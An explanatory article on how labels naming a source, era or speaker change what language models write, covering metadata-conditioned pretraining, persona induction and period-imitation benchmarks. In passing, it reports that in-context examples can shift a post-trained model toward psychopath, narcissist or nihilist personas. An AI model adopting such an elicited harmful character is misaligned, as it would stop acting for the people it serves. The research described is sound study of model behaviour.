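# How Labelling Text with a Source, Era or Historical Figure Changes What a Language Model Does

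## What is a label, and why would it change what a model writes?

A label is any wording, in or before a text, that states or implies its source, date, author, speaker or manner of production. Examples include the web address above an article and "Boston, 1851" at the top of a letter. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Because those probabilities depend on all the text so far, a label can change what the model writes next, even in answer to an unrelated question.

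Engineers want to use labels to control a model's style and content. Social scientists use models as stand-ins for survey respondents and need to know what a description of a person changes in the model's answers. Safety researchers worry that harmless-looking text can bring out a harmful character in a model. A single piece of probability theory, which starts from how developers train models, explains a good part of what all three groups observe.

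### From predicting text to answering questions

Models handle text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model's task as predicting which tokens are most likely to come next, if the sequence comes from the same distribution as the public text of the internet. During training on a vast amount of text, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters so that the tokens that actually came next receive higher probability. To generate text, software draws one token from the predicted probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The text so far is called the context, and making a prediction depend on it is called conditioning.

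A model with only this training is called a base model. Its training doesn't reward it for being helpful, so it may respond to a question with an answer, or with more questions, as if the first were part of an exam paper.

Developers turn a base model into a chatbot using a dialogue format. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that even a base model can act as a rudimentary assistant if its input looks like a transcript between a user and a character called the Assistant. One early version put fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. Post-training adjusts the model's parameters again to make the Assistant's replies more helpful and accurate. The Assistant is a persona, meaning a character the model can speak as, with its own style, beliefs and values. The model can also speak as other characters, because predicting novels, forum threads and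 Barack Obama's speeches requires some model of the people in them. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes models as able to represent many personas but typically defaulting to the Assistant.

System prompts and in-context examples are two ways of shaping the context that come up often. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation, usually where the user can't see them. In-context examples are question and answer pairs in the prompt, which influence the model without changing its parameters. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, give the example of a prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". OpenAI's GPT-3 then gives the highest probability to "Polish", even though the prompt doesn't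 say that the task is to give nationalities. Fine-tuning is further training on a small dataset, which does change the parameters.

### The mixture formula

Training text comes from many sources, and most of it carries no marking of which. A model that predicts well therefore has to extract from the context some indication of what sort of text it is dealing with. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, a paper from 2025, uses the name "contextual inference" for this. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write it down for a simplified training set that mixes only Wikipedia and Reddit:

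p(token | context) = Σ_f p(token | context, f) × p(f | context)

Here f stands for a source, and the sum runs over all sources. The factor p(token | context, f) is the probability that the token would come next if the text came from source f. The factor p(f | context) is the weight of that source, which is the probability, given the context, that the text came from f. A label changes the weights and leaves the first factor the same for each source.

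Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose there are only two sources, an encyclopaedia and a forum. A certain formal sentence has a probability of 0.30 of coming next in the encyclopaedia and 0.02 on the forum. (Real sentences have far smaller probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same, and the formula holds for a whole sentence as well as for one token.) With no label, the encyclopaedia has a weight of 0.2 and the forum 0.8, so the sentence gets

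0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.076

Now someone puts the encyclopaedia's web address at the top, and its weight rises to 0.95:

0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.286

The sentence is now nearly four times as probable, although the address contains no information about the sentence's subject. No label can raise the probability above 0.30, the encyclopaedia's own rate. The label makes no difference where the encyclopaedia and the forum would continue the text in the same way, so its effects should be largest on matters where sources differ, such as tone, contested opinions and facts that have changed over time.

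By Bayes' rule, a source's weight after some context is proportional to its weight beforehand multiplied by the probability that the source would have produced that context. The odds on a source are its probability divided by one minus that probability. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) write the rule using the logarithm of the odds, because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. In the invented example, the label raises the odds on the encyclopaedia from 0.25 (0.2 divided by 0.8) to 19 (0.95 divided by 0.05). This multiplies the odds by 76 and adds about 4.3 to their natural logarithm.

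Later text can undo this. If three chatty sentences follow the address, and each is four times as likely on the forum as in the encyclopaedia, they divide the encyclopaedia's odds by 64. Its weight drops to about 0.23, and the probability of the formal sentence falls back to 0.084, close to where it began. Castillo and colleagues conclude that whoever writes the context controls the weights, and that a few Reddit-like sentences could switch a model into a "Reddit mode". The log-odds scale also explains why such changes can look abrupt. When the log odds shift by one, a probability near one half changes a lot but one near 0 or 1 hardly changes, so several weak clues may seem to have no effect until one more produces a large change.

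### How far real models follow it

The formula always holds for a pile of mixed text because it is a basic law of probability. It is an idealisation when applied to a model, and the case for it is stronger for some models than for others.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) gives the argument for base models. Training minimises the divergence between the model's predictions and the text it learns from. With enough representative text and complete training, the predictions should approach the distribution of what human writers would have put next, which is a mixture. Kang and colleagues use the same algebra as Castillo and colleagues, but sum over speakers in particular states of mind, with their emotions, beliefs and goals, instead of over websites. They add that a few traits, such as an age and a region, still leave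 a huge range of possible people. Two runs from the same short description can therefore produce people who contradict each other, which they don't consider an error because the description was true of both.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether models satisfy the martingale property, a requirement of Bayesian learning. Roughly, when the order of the data does not matter, adding a model's own generated data to its context should leave its predictions unchanged on average, because that data contains no new information. In three experiments they found violations of this property, and the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires. They regard the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian as falsified.

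Bigelow and colleagues got a much better fit with a looser version of the theory. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small post-trained model from Meta, up to 128 in-context examples of a persona agreeing or disagreeing with statements. The five personas included a psychopath, a narcissist and a moral nihilist. As examples were added, the probability of answering in character rose along an S-shaped curve, and their equation predicted the model's probabilities on data held back from the fitting with a correlation of 0.98. But the equation counts each new example for less than the one before, whereas strict Bayesian reasoning would count independent examples equally. The two results are compatible, because context shifts the weights predictably but doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly.

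Post-training makes the formula harder to apply. Developers want one consistent voice, and Kang and colleagues argue that this makes the speaker's personality largely independent of the context, which then determines only things like the speaker's goals. In the formula, the Assistant would have nearly all the weight before the user types anything. They add that post-trained models are more sensitive to particular words that can be mistaken for instructions. Still, Bigelow and colleagues worked with post-trained models, and 128 examples or fewer were enough to shift them away from the Assistant's usual answers. It seems better to treat the Assistant as very likely at the start than as fixed.

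### Four effects that are easy to confuse

Asked what causes fever, many physicians of 1750 would have answered "bad air". At least four kinds of prompt might make a model more favourable to that answer, and the formula explains some of them better than others.

**An instruction to play a role** directs the model to answer as, for example, a London physician of 1750. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses system prompts of this type, which set out a historical figure's identity, era, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge. For a base model, such a prompt works like the opening of a play, and the formula applies to it as to any other text. A post-trained model has been heavily trained to follow instructions, so it may produce "bad air" because the Assistant is complying with a request to imitate someone. In that case the weight has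 stayed on the Assistant, and explaining the answer also requires an account of instruction-following.

**A label can describe the text being continued**, as when "From a handbook of physic, London, 1750" stands above an unfinished paragraph about fevers. The formula applies directly here, because the label is evidence about the source and the model's output is part of the labelled text. This assumes that training has linked labels of that form to texts of that kind. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) found that adding a suitable web address to the prompt barely changed the task scores of an ordinarily trained model, but helped more when the model had been trained on documents with addresses above them.

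A prompt can imply a speaker without naming one. Suppose it contains first-person answers to questions about an apprenticeship to an apothecary, the price of a good wig and a coach journey to Bath, followed by the question about fever. Kim, Berczi and Ududec (2026) use the term "persona induction" for cases where biographical facts lead a model to answer as the figure they fit, on questions the facts don't cover. The formula covers this if f ranges over speakers. Xie and colleagues supply some of the mathematics. They proved, for a simplified kind of training text, that a model's predictions converge on the hidden concept the examples share, under two conditions. The concept must belong to the family behind the training text, and each example must carry more information about the concept than the prompt's unnatural format obscures.

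A post-trained model starts out likely to answer as the Assistant, and the facts have to outweigh that. The model may also take the facts as a hint that the user wants role play. The answer "bad air" would look the same whether the model had stopped answering as the Assistant or was answering as the Assistant playing a role.

A label can name the author of a text the model is asked to judge. For example, a prompt might quote a paragraph that blames fever on bad air and ask how accurate it is. Only the stated author changes, from a physician of 1750 to a medical student of today. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used this design and reports that four models agreed less with the same statements when the stated author was a person from China.

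The formula alone does not explain this result. The label describes the quoted paragraph, but the model's tokens form the verdict, which the same judge writes in both versions. The weight on that judge need not change, but the other factor, p(token | context, f), can, because the context now contains a different author for the judge to react to. To explain the result, one would have to show that human reviewers in the training text grade by reputation and the model reproduces the habit, that post-training introduced the preference, or that the author's identity is a fair clue to accuracy. These explanations have very different implications for anyone using a model as a referee.

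### Where the idea came from

The first large demonstration used labels that developers added deliberately. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) at Salesforce Research trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 gigabytes of text, with a "control code" at the start of every training sequence. Most codes named the text's source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or one of 45 Reddit forums. Given the opening "A knife", the model wrote a scene with a scream under the horror code and a satisfied customer's review under the reviews code. Some training documents also carried their web address, so users could prompt the model with invented addresses. Given an invented CNN address about a US president meeting the British prime minister, the model named George W. Bush when the address contained the year 2007, Barack Obama for 2014 and Donald Trump for 2018. These are chosen examples,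 not success rates, but they show that a label can change both the genre and the content of what a model writes.

Keskar and colleagues also used Bayes' rule to run the calculation backwards and rank the sources most likely to have produced a given sentence. The ranking for "Global warming is a lie" changed when they removed the full stop. The weights in a real model evidently respond to details that a sensible reader would not treat as evidence of the source.

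Later writers argued that ordinary models do something similar without codes. In September 2022 the pseudonymous author janus published *Simulators*, an essay that distinguishes the simulator (the trained model) from the simulacra (the characters that appear in its output). On this view, training makes a base model realistic, which includes reproducing errors where people would make them, so it is a mistake to treat the model as an oracle.

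*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrates the mechanism in a small experiment. Andreas invented an encyclopaedia with three types of author. One type believed one set of propositions, another believed a different set, and the third believed all of them, even those that contradicted each other. He trained a small network on 10,000 of their articles without author labels. A simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, it generated that type's propositions 89% of the time. So, at least in this toy world, something like the weights existed inside the network and controlled its output.

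His evidence from real models is harder to interpret. In one test he cites, other researchers asked models questions that people often get wrong. A prompt that presented the answers as the careful work of a "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from roughly 38% to 58%, while a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%. But the professor prompt also contained truthful sample answers, so it is impossible to tell how much of the increase came from the professor label.

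Shanahan and colleagues applied the idea to chatbots in 2023 and called it role play, with the caveat that no single part is fixed in advance. They compare it to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is supposed to have an object in mind. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. Each answer had only narrowed the range of possible objects, and Shanahan and colleagues think of a chatbot's character in the same way. Marks and colleagues, who don't claim the idea as their own, extend it to present-day assistants in their persona selection model, which treats post-training as refining one of the many characters a base model can produce.

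## Does naming a website or other source change the text a model produces?

Naming a source does change the text a model produces, but how much depends on how developers trained the model and on whether sources differ in what the test measures. The best evidence comes from metadata conditioning, in which developers put information about each document, such as its web domain, above its text during pretraining (the first stage of training, on raw text). Keskar and colleagues' control codes were an early form of this. Experiments since 2023 measure the size of the effects, and several also test the labels on models trained without them.

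### Training with the web domain attached

Gao and colleagues put the domain name above every document for the first 90% of training, so an article about Bill Gates began with a line giving Wikipedia's domain. For the last 10%, which they call the cooldown, they trained on documents without the domain name. Throughout, they computed the training loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces, only on the document's tokens. The model could therefore use the domain to predict the document but was not trained to predict the domain. In early trials, including the domain in the loss made results slightly worse.

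Researchers trained models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters on labelled text and compared each with an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text without labels. They averaged each model's scores on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, with no label in the prompt. At 1.6 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens, the labelled model averaged 56.7 and the ordinary one 55.7. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so the labelled model reached the same score with a third less data. The gain from labels was 0.2 points at 600 million parameters and 0.6 at both 3 billion and 8 billion.

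These differences are small and come from single runs. However, Gao and colleagues repeated the last tenth of the ordinary model's training on three different sets of text, and the average varied by only about 0.1 points. That makes chance a less likely explanation, although it doesn't account for variation from the first nine tenths.

The model needed the cooldown to perform well without labels. When every document carried a label to the end of training, the model's average score without a label fell to 50.3, and it scored 37.2 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, compared with 64.8 for the ordinary model.

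### Real and invented domains in the prompt

Gao and colleagues then gave the 1.6-billion-parameter labelled model four of the tests with no sample questions. They headed the test questions with the domain of either 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts, or Fact Monster, a trivia site.

| Label above the question | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
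| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| 4chan | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| Fact Monster | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

On CommonsenseQA, scores under the two labels differ by 7.3 points, although neither label contains any information about the questions. Most of the gap comes from the trivia label raising the score. With around 1,000 questions, sampling error on a single score is about 1.6 points, so the 1.1-point drop under 4chan is weak evidence by itself, but scores fell under 4chan on all four tests. In terms of the mixture formula, the trivia label may help because a bare question could come from many kinds of page, and the label shifts weight to pages where a correct answer usually follows.

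The domain doesn't have to exist. Gao and colleagues made up suitable names for all ten tests, such as "factquizmaster" for OpenBookQA and "socialskillsassessment" for a test about social situations. They didn't try alternatives, so they can't have picked the names that scored best. The labelled model's average rose from 56.7 to 57.2. The gain may be smaller partly because these prompts also contained five sample questions with answers, which already show what kind of text the model is continuing and leave less for a label to add.

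Labels had a larger effect on tone. Gao and colleagues generated 4,096 passages from an empty prompt and 4,096 under Wikipedia's domain, then used an automatic classifier to score them for toxicity, meaning insults, threats and similar language. The Wikipedia label reduced the toxicity of the labelled model's text several-fold.

### Do ordinary models respond too?

Most models are not trained this way, so the comparison with an ordinary model matters more than any of the scores above. Using the same invented domains raised the ordinary model's average from 55.7 to 55.8. On individual tests, its score rose from 35.2 to 37.1 on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, but fell from 75.1 to 73.8 on ARC-Easy. Labelled training evidently taught the other model to treat an unfamiliar domain as a clue about what follows.

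Yet Wikipedia's domain also lowered the ordinary model's toxicity, though by less. The difference from the quiz results likely has a few causes. Wikipedia's address appears all over the web, so an ordinary model could have learned to associate it with encyclopaedic prose, whereas an invented quiz site's address wasn't in its training data. Sources also differ far more in how rude they are than in how they would answer a quiz question. And in the toxicity test the label was the entire prompt, with no sample questions to weaken its effect. Gao and colleagues didn't report the ordinary model's scores under 4chan or Fact Monster, so their control doesn't cover the most striking result in the table.

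Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) made a more complete comparison in *MAPLE*. They trained models on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news, with or without the web address, country and continent above each article. They then asked 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency releases census figures. Each question was asked twice, with a different country and continent in the header. The model was counted as switching if, both times, it ranked the answer for the country in the header above the other country's answer.

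| Model size | Ordinary training, label in prompt | Labelled training, label in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.04% | 7.78% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.36% | 24.13% |

Most of the switching happens without training on labelled text. Tripling the model's size increased switching much more than adding labels to its training text did, though Mukherjee and colleagues had no budget to test anything above 3 billion parameters. The result is consistent with Gao and colleagues' control if a label's effect depends on whether ordinary text has already linked it to the content. For example, "Japan" very often appears beside the names of Japanese institutions. Still, the better 3-billion-parameter model failed to switch on three quarters of the pairs, although the label should have determined the answer.

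Labels also can't make up for text the model has never seen. When Mukherjee and colleagues left one continent's news out of training, the models predicted that continent's articles less well, with or without labels.

### Grouping or meaning?

A domain name marks which documents come from the same site, and it also contains readable words. To separate these two effects, Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a meaningless random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", which appeared above every page from that site. The average score, again without labels in the prompt, was 56.7, the same as with real names. Shortening the domains to endings such as "org", which groups millions of unrelated pages together, reduced the score to 56.2. Short topic descriptions written by another model, such as "technology leader biography", gave 56.6.

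So labels only need to sort documents into useful groups to improve training. Gao and colleagues guess that the model may learn which groups are worth learning from, or may use the groups to organise what it learns without judging their quality.

Grouping can account for the faster learning, but the test doesn't show that meaning is irrelevant after training. An invented domain can steer the model only because its parts are readable. For example, "factquizmaster" belongs to no group in the training data, but it contains "fact" and "quiz". A new random string would give the model no information about what kind of text to produce.

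### Which labels speed up training

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages labelled with the full web address, a rating from 0 to 5 for educational quality, or a category for topic and format. Only the address sped up training. With it, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match the score that a model trained without labels reached at 100 billion. The address raised the average score from 46.7 to 47.8 when the prompt included five sample questions, but only from 46.7 to 46.9 without them. Combining the address with the quality rating lowered the five-sample average to 46.1, below that of the model trained without labels.

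They also ran Gao and colleagues' recipe, including its cooldown, and got 46.7, no better than ordinary training. They suggest that different data, models or testing software could be responsible. Their own version with web addresses did help, so this result doesn't refute the general finding, but it makes the figure of 33% less data look specific to one set-up.

Six months later, the same laboratory found that the other labels had been too coarse. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) gave the quality score to one decimal place and let a language model describe topics freely rather than choose from a list. Both labels now raised the average to 47.3, compared with 47.7 for the web address and 46.7 for ordinary training. Using the web address and the finer score together sped up early learning, but the advantage disappeared by the end of training.

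They also tested parts of the address separately. The site's domain alone gave 47.2 and the rest of the address after it gave 46.9, both lower than the full address. The opening "https", which is the same everywhere, gave 46.6, even though the model directed most of its attention to it. (Attention weights indicate how much a model draws on each earlier token.) Heavy attention to a label is therefore poor evidence that the label is useful.

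Two of their other results complicate the grouping explanation. Free-form topic descriptions helped just as much when they came after the document, where they can't help to predict it. Having to predict the description may have trained the model to track the topic better. The average also rose to 47.1 when every document began with the same five meaningless tokens, which can't group documents because they are identical. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues found that attention to these tokens differed between good and bad documents, so the model was apparently using them to track quality. Some of the benefit of labelled training may come from having spare tokens at the start of a text, whatever they contain.

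### Turning a label up

A label that doesn't speed up training can still steer the result. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi's topic and format categories had no effect on learning speed, but they worked well as controls. To strengthen them, the researchers ran the model with and without the label and exaggerated the difference between the two sets of scores for the next token:

adjusted score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

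At γ = 0 the label has no effect, and at γ = 1 it has its normal effect. Because these scores work like logarithms of probabilities, at γ = 2 a word that the label normally makes five times as likely becomes twenty-five times as likely, before the software rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

The researchers had a model complete "Julius Caesar was assassinated because" under a label for a personal blog on fashion and beauty. At γ = 1, the model wrote that the assassins feared his power, then turned to Roman clothing. At γ = 2, it wrote that he died because "of his taste in makeup", and at γ = 4, because he wore too much jewellery. When the labels were web addresses, the model continued "Paris is known for" with a numbered list under the *New York Times* address and with film fans re-enacting French movies under the Reddit address. Under the address of a medical news site, it falsely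 claimed that insulin and X-rays were discovered in Paris. These are selected examples, but they illustrate the risk that a strong label will keep the text on the source's usual subject even when that makes the text false.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi also had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate, out of 10, continuations of 50 health prompts and 50 history prompts. With a health label at γ = 1.5, the labelled model's rating rose from 8.01 to 9.07, while the ordinary model's fell from 7.75 to 7.66. But with the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*'s web address above the history prompts, the ordinary model's rating also rose, from 4.88 to 6.45. This again suggests that ordinary models can use a well-known source as a label but make less use of an unfamiliar format.

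### When labelled training does harm

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, looked for a downside to labelling by using artificial languages, where they knew exactly what a label meant. A program built each sequence in five steps, using one of two sets of rules at each step, which gave 32 possible grammars. A label showed which rules the program had used for none, one, three or all five of the steps. Half of the training sequences carried the label, and the rest had blanks in its place.

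In the test, the model received the start of a sequence without a label and had to complete it. The table shows the share of completions that obeyed the combined rules.

| Steps revealed in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt | 50-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.810 | 0.834 | 0.816 | 0.834 |
| 1 | 0.802 | 0.820 | 0.884 | 0.860 |
| 3 | 0.072 | 0.884 | 0.878 | 0.856 |
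| 5 | 0.000 | 0.740 | 0.830 | 0.824 |

Models trained with detailed labels performed far worse than the unlabelled model when the prompt was five tokens long. With longer prompts they matched it, and some did slightly better.

Higuchi and colleagues explain this using the mixture formula, with the label in place of the source. A model has to learn how texts continue under each label and how to infer the label from the prompt. Labels in the training text make it easier to learn how texts continue, because they reveal which grammar is in use, but they give the model less practice at inferring the grammar from the text alone. A long prompt makes that inference easy anyway, so only the benefit remains. To check this, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the label from the models' internal activations. After five tokens, the classifiers did no better than chance on models trained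 with three or five steps revealed. By 50 tokens, most of the gap between these models and the one trained without labels had closed.

The explanation fits Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi's finding that web addresses helped only when the prompt contained sample questions. But it doesn't fully account for why one model completed four sequences in five correctly and the other none, when both predicted the next token almost equally well at the same early position in the sequence. The loss was 0.8866 with labels and 0.8867 without. The unlabelled model also scored zero from a one-token prompt, so the way the test generates text may exaggerate the collapse, which makes the size of the effect less believable than its direction.

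Developers still use labels when training large models. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters, trained on 17.2 trillion tokens of text. The company put a readable label before each training example, giving its content type (such as code, book or web page), language, subject area and source. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, StepFun also trained the model to predict the label. It then excluded the label from the loss, hypothesizing that the model had learned to use it. StepFun's description of the method doesn't compare the model with one trained without labels, so it shows that developers consider labels worth using at this scale but not how much labels help.

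### Labels for quality

A label can also rate a text instead of naming where it came from. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used such labels to make a model less offensive. They used a classifier to score every sentence in the training data for toxicity, and put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of each one. They then had the model generate text starting from the "good" marker. In 4,096 samples from a small model of 124 million parameters, the average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training.

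Tagging offensive text instead of deleting it lets the model learn from all of the text and also learn which part not to imitate. Of the methods that Korbak and colleagues tried, tagging gave the best overall balance between reducing unwanted text and preserving the model's general abilities. Tagging single sentences worked much better than tagging whole documents, and tagging throughout pretraining reduced toxicity far more than adding tags in a short later stage.

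However, the same classifier assigned the tags and graded the output. The thirteenfold drop therefore shows that the tag controls what the classifier detects, which may differ slightly from what a human reader would find offensive.

Quality labels improve accuracy less than web addresses or topic labels do. In Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi's experiment, putting the top quality score above the test questions raised the average accuracy of the model trained with such scores from 46.6 to 47.0. Suitable web addresses and topic labels raised the averages of the models trained with them by 0.5 and 0.8 points respectively.

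### "According to Wikipedia"

Chatbot users can't change a model's training, but they can name a source in their request. In *According to*, Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) added phrases such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to questions and measured how much of the answer's wording matched text in Wikipedia. The phrase improved both this quoting score and performance on the task in nearly every test, mostly by 5 to 15%. These percentages are relative to the score without the phrase, so a 10% improvement on a score of 30 is 3 points.

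A follow-up, *Verifiable by Design* (2024), found a smaller effect. The phrase raised the quoting score of Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat from 34.9 to 36.2, a relative gain of about 4%. Generating 32 answers and keeping the one that quoted most raised the score to 50.4, and training the model to quote raised it to 54.5. The model could apparently quote Wikipedia far more than it did with the phrase alone.

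The phrase is both a label and an instruction, and the quoting score can't show which one produced the effect. The score also measures only shared wording, so an answer can contain Wikipedia's sentences, score well and still be wrong. Both experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, and the size of the effect may be quite different in current assistants, which follow instructions much more reliably.

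## Can a date or an era make a model answer as if it lived then?

A date in the prompt easily changes the year a model gives when asked, and the best recent models can closely imitate the prose of a chosen decade. Making a model's facts and attitudes fit the period is harder.

Users can set an era by stating a date, as in "The current year is 1913", or by giving the model text from the period to continue. Developers can also fine-tune a model on period material. Researchers judge the results by different standards, which often lead to different conclusions. Some check whether the wording fits the period, some ask the model what year it is, and some check whether its answers contain only what a person of that time could have known or believed.

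### Stating a date

Early work used metadata conditioning with a date in place of a web domain. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) tested T5, a Google model, on facts that are true only in certain years, and T5 did poorly. Training on news helped, and putting the date in front of each text helped the model memorise such facts better still.

Chatbot users can give a model a date only in the prompt. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of doing so in two ways: they asked models for the current year, and they had models continue phrases such as "In 1960 there" and "In 2030 there". A model that treats 2023 as the present should favour "was" after 1960 and "will" after 2030. The year at which the past tense stops being the more likely choice therefore indicates which year the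 model treats as the present.

One experiment gave a small model, OLMo 2 1B, a system prompt stating the current year, for each year from 1900 to 2250. After fine-tuning with a line like this, the model named the stated year 94.6% of the time. Its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time, and the year they implied always fell between 2019 and 2030. So a model told that it is 1900 will usually give 1900 as the current year but write about 1960 in the past tense.

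Some larger models did better. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B named the right year every time and used the tense that fit that year 53.3% of the time, but no other model reached 40% on tense. These figures count only exact matches, so they may not capture some partial shifts.

When van Adrichem and colleagues shifted every year in the fine-tuning data by a fixed number, the year the model gave as the current one shifted accurately, but the year implied by its tenses moved only when the target was close to the present. With a target of 1988, the tenses still implied 2020. Editing the model's parameters directly moved the tenses to 1988, but the model still gave the current year as 2023. van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that models learn the link between years and tenses in pretraining, and learn separately to name the current year in post-training. The year a model gives is therefore poor evidence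 that anything else about its answers has changed.

### Telling a model to ignore what came later

People who test forecasting methods on past events need a model that doesn't use its knowledge of the outcome. One easy approach is to tell the model to act as if its knowledge stopped on a certain date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) introduced three sets of questions to test whether this works, covering facts that changed after the cutoff date, words that gained new meanings after it, and outcomes that depend on a later event the question doesn't ask about.

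In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120b on these questions. A plain instruction worked on 65% to 81% of the questions about facts, depending on the model, and on about two thirds of the questions about words, but on only 39% to 62% of those about indirect consequences.

Asking GPT-4o to think step by step halved its success rate on the questions about consequences, from 50.5% to 25.1%. Asai and colleagues suspect that this reasoning brings up relevant facts from after the cutoff. When GPT-4o instead restated its cutoff in a sentence and then recalled relevant facts with their dates before answering, its success rate rose to 66.4%.

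Llama also had to say whether each of 900 historical events had ever happened, with the cutoff set zero to nine years before the event. It correctly said no 72.0% of the time with the plain instruction and 89.5% with the two extra steps. Llama had already dated every event correctly without a cutoff, so the failures were not due to ignorance. But the right answer under a cutoff was always "no", so a model that denied everything would have scored 100%. The test can't distinguish a model that reasons as if it were living in the cutoff year from one that has become generally reluctant to confirm events.

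### Giving the model period prose

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o a long paragraph of real prose, told it that the passage came from a book published in, for example, 1913, and asked it to continue in the same style. They compared GPT-4o with GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, and with a version of GPT-4o-mini they had fine-tuned on about 2,000 passages from 1905 to 1914.

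People are bad at dating short passages, so the researchers trained another model on a collection of American texts to estimate publication dates. They measured how far the estimated dates for each model's output differed from those for real passages, on a scale where zero means the two sets of dates have the same distribution. GPT-4o scored 0.310, and its output most often looked like twenty-first-century prose. Giving it 20 sample passages instead of one didn't help (0.350). GPT-1914 scored 0.006 and the fine-tuned model 0.002.

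Fine-tuning had solved the problem by this measure, but the date estimator probably relies on coarse features of style. For a harder test, the researchers chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One was an encyclopaedia entry on beriberi, a vitamin-deficiency disease that writers of the time often blamed on a fungus. They turned the passages into questions, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini again on some of them and tested it on the rest. Experts judged whether each answer was plausible for a writer in 1914. A new group of experts then saw the real passage alongside three model answers and tried to pick it out.

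| Source of the answer | Judged plausible for 1914 | Picked as the real passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 64.2% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 80.0% | 30% |
| Real prose, 1905–1914 | not tested | 56% |

Fine-tuning made the smaller model more convincing than the larger one, yet the experts still picked the real passage nearly twice as often. The plausibility scores are less reliable because the raters agreed only moderately and some had to look up what people knew in 1914. The scores also don't penalise disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", which nobody living in 1914 could have written, even if the facts are right. These disclaimers appeared in up to 20% of outputs, depending on the model.

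### How much newer models have improved

The finding that prompting barely works is now out of date. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question comes with a context, such as a history of education published in 1922 by an Indian nationalist. The hardest questions require the model to write a passage or a line of dialogue that fits the context.

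A language model graded the content of these passages by comparing them with real and unsuitable answers, on a scale where real answers average 90. Two smaller models graded the style, one by estimating each passage's date and the other by distinguishing real historical prose from machine-written text. Higher scores are better, except for the error in years, where a positive number means the prose looked too modern.

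| Model | Content of passages | Fit to the date | Error in years | Resemblance to real prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 19.6 | 79.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.0 | 65.8 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 53.8 | 98.9 | 2.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.4 | 99.3 | 4.0 | 23.7 |

With only a prompt, GPT-6 Astra matches the target date about as well as a fine-tuned model does, but its prose is still easy to recognise as a machine's. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues describe the remaining fault as caricature. Characters in nineteenth-century dialogue say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and women are exaggeratedly pious. Reasoning models can evidently recognise period writing better than they can produce it. When the researchers showed them their own weak answers next to the real ones, the models chose the real answer 71% to 84% of the time.

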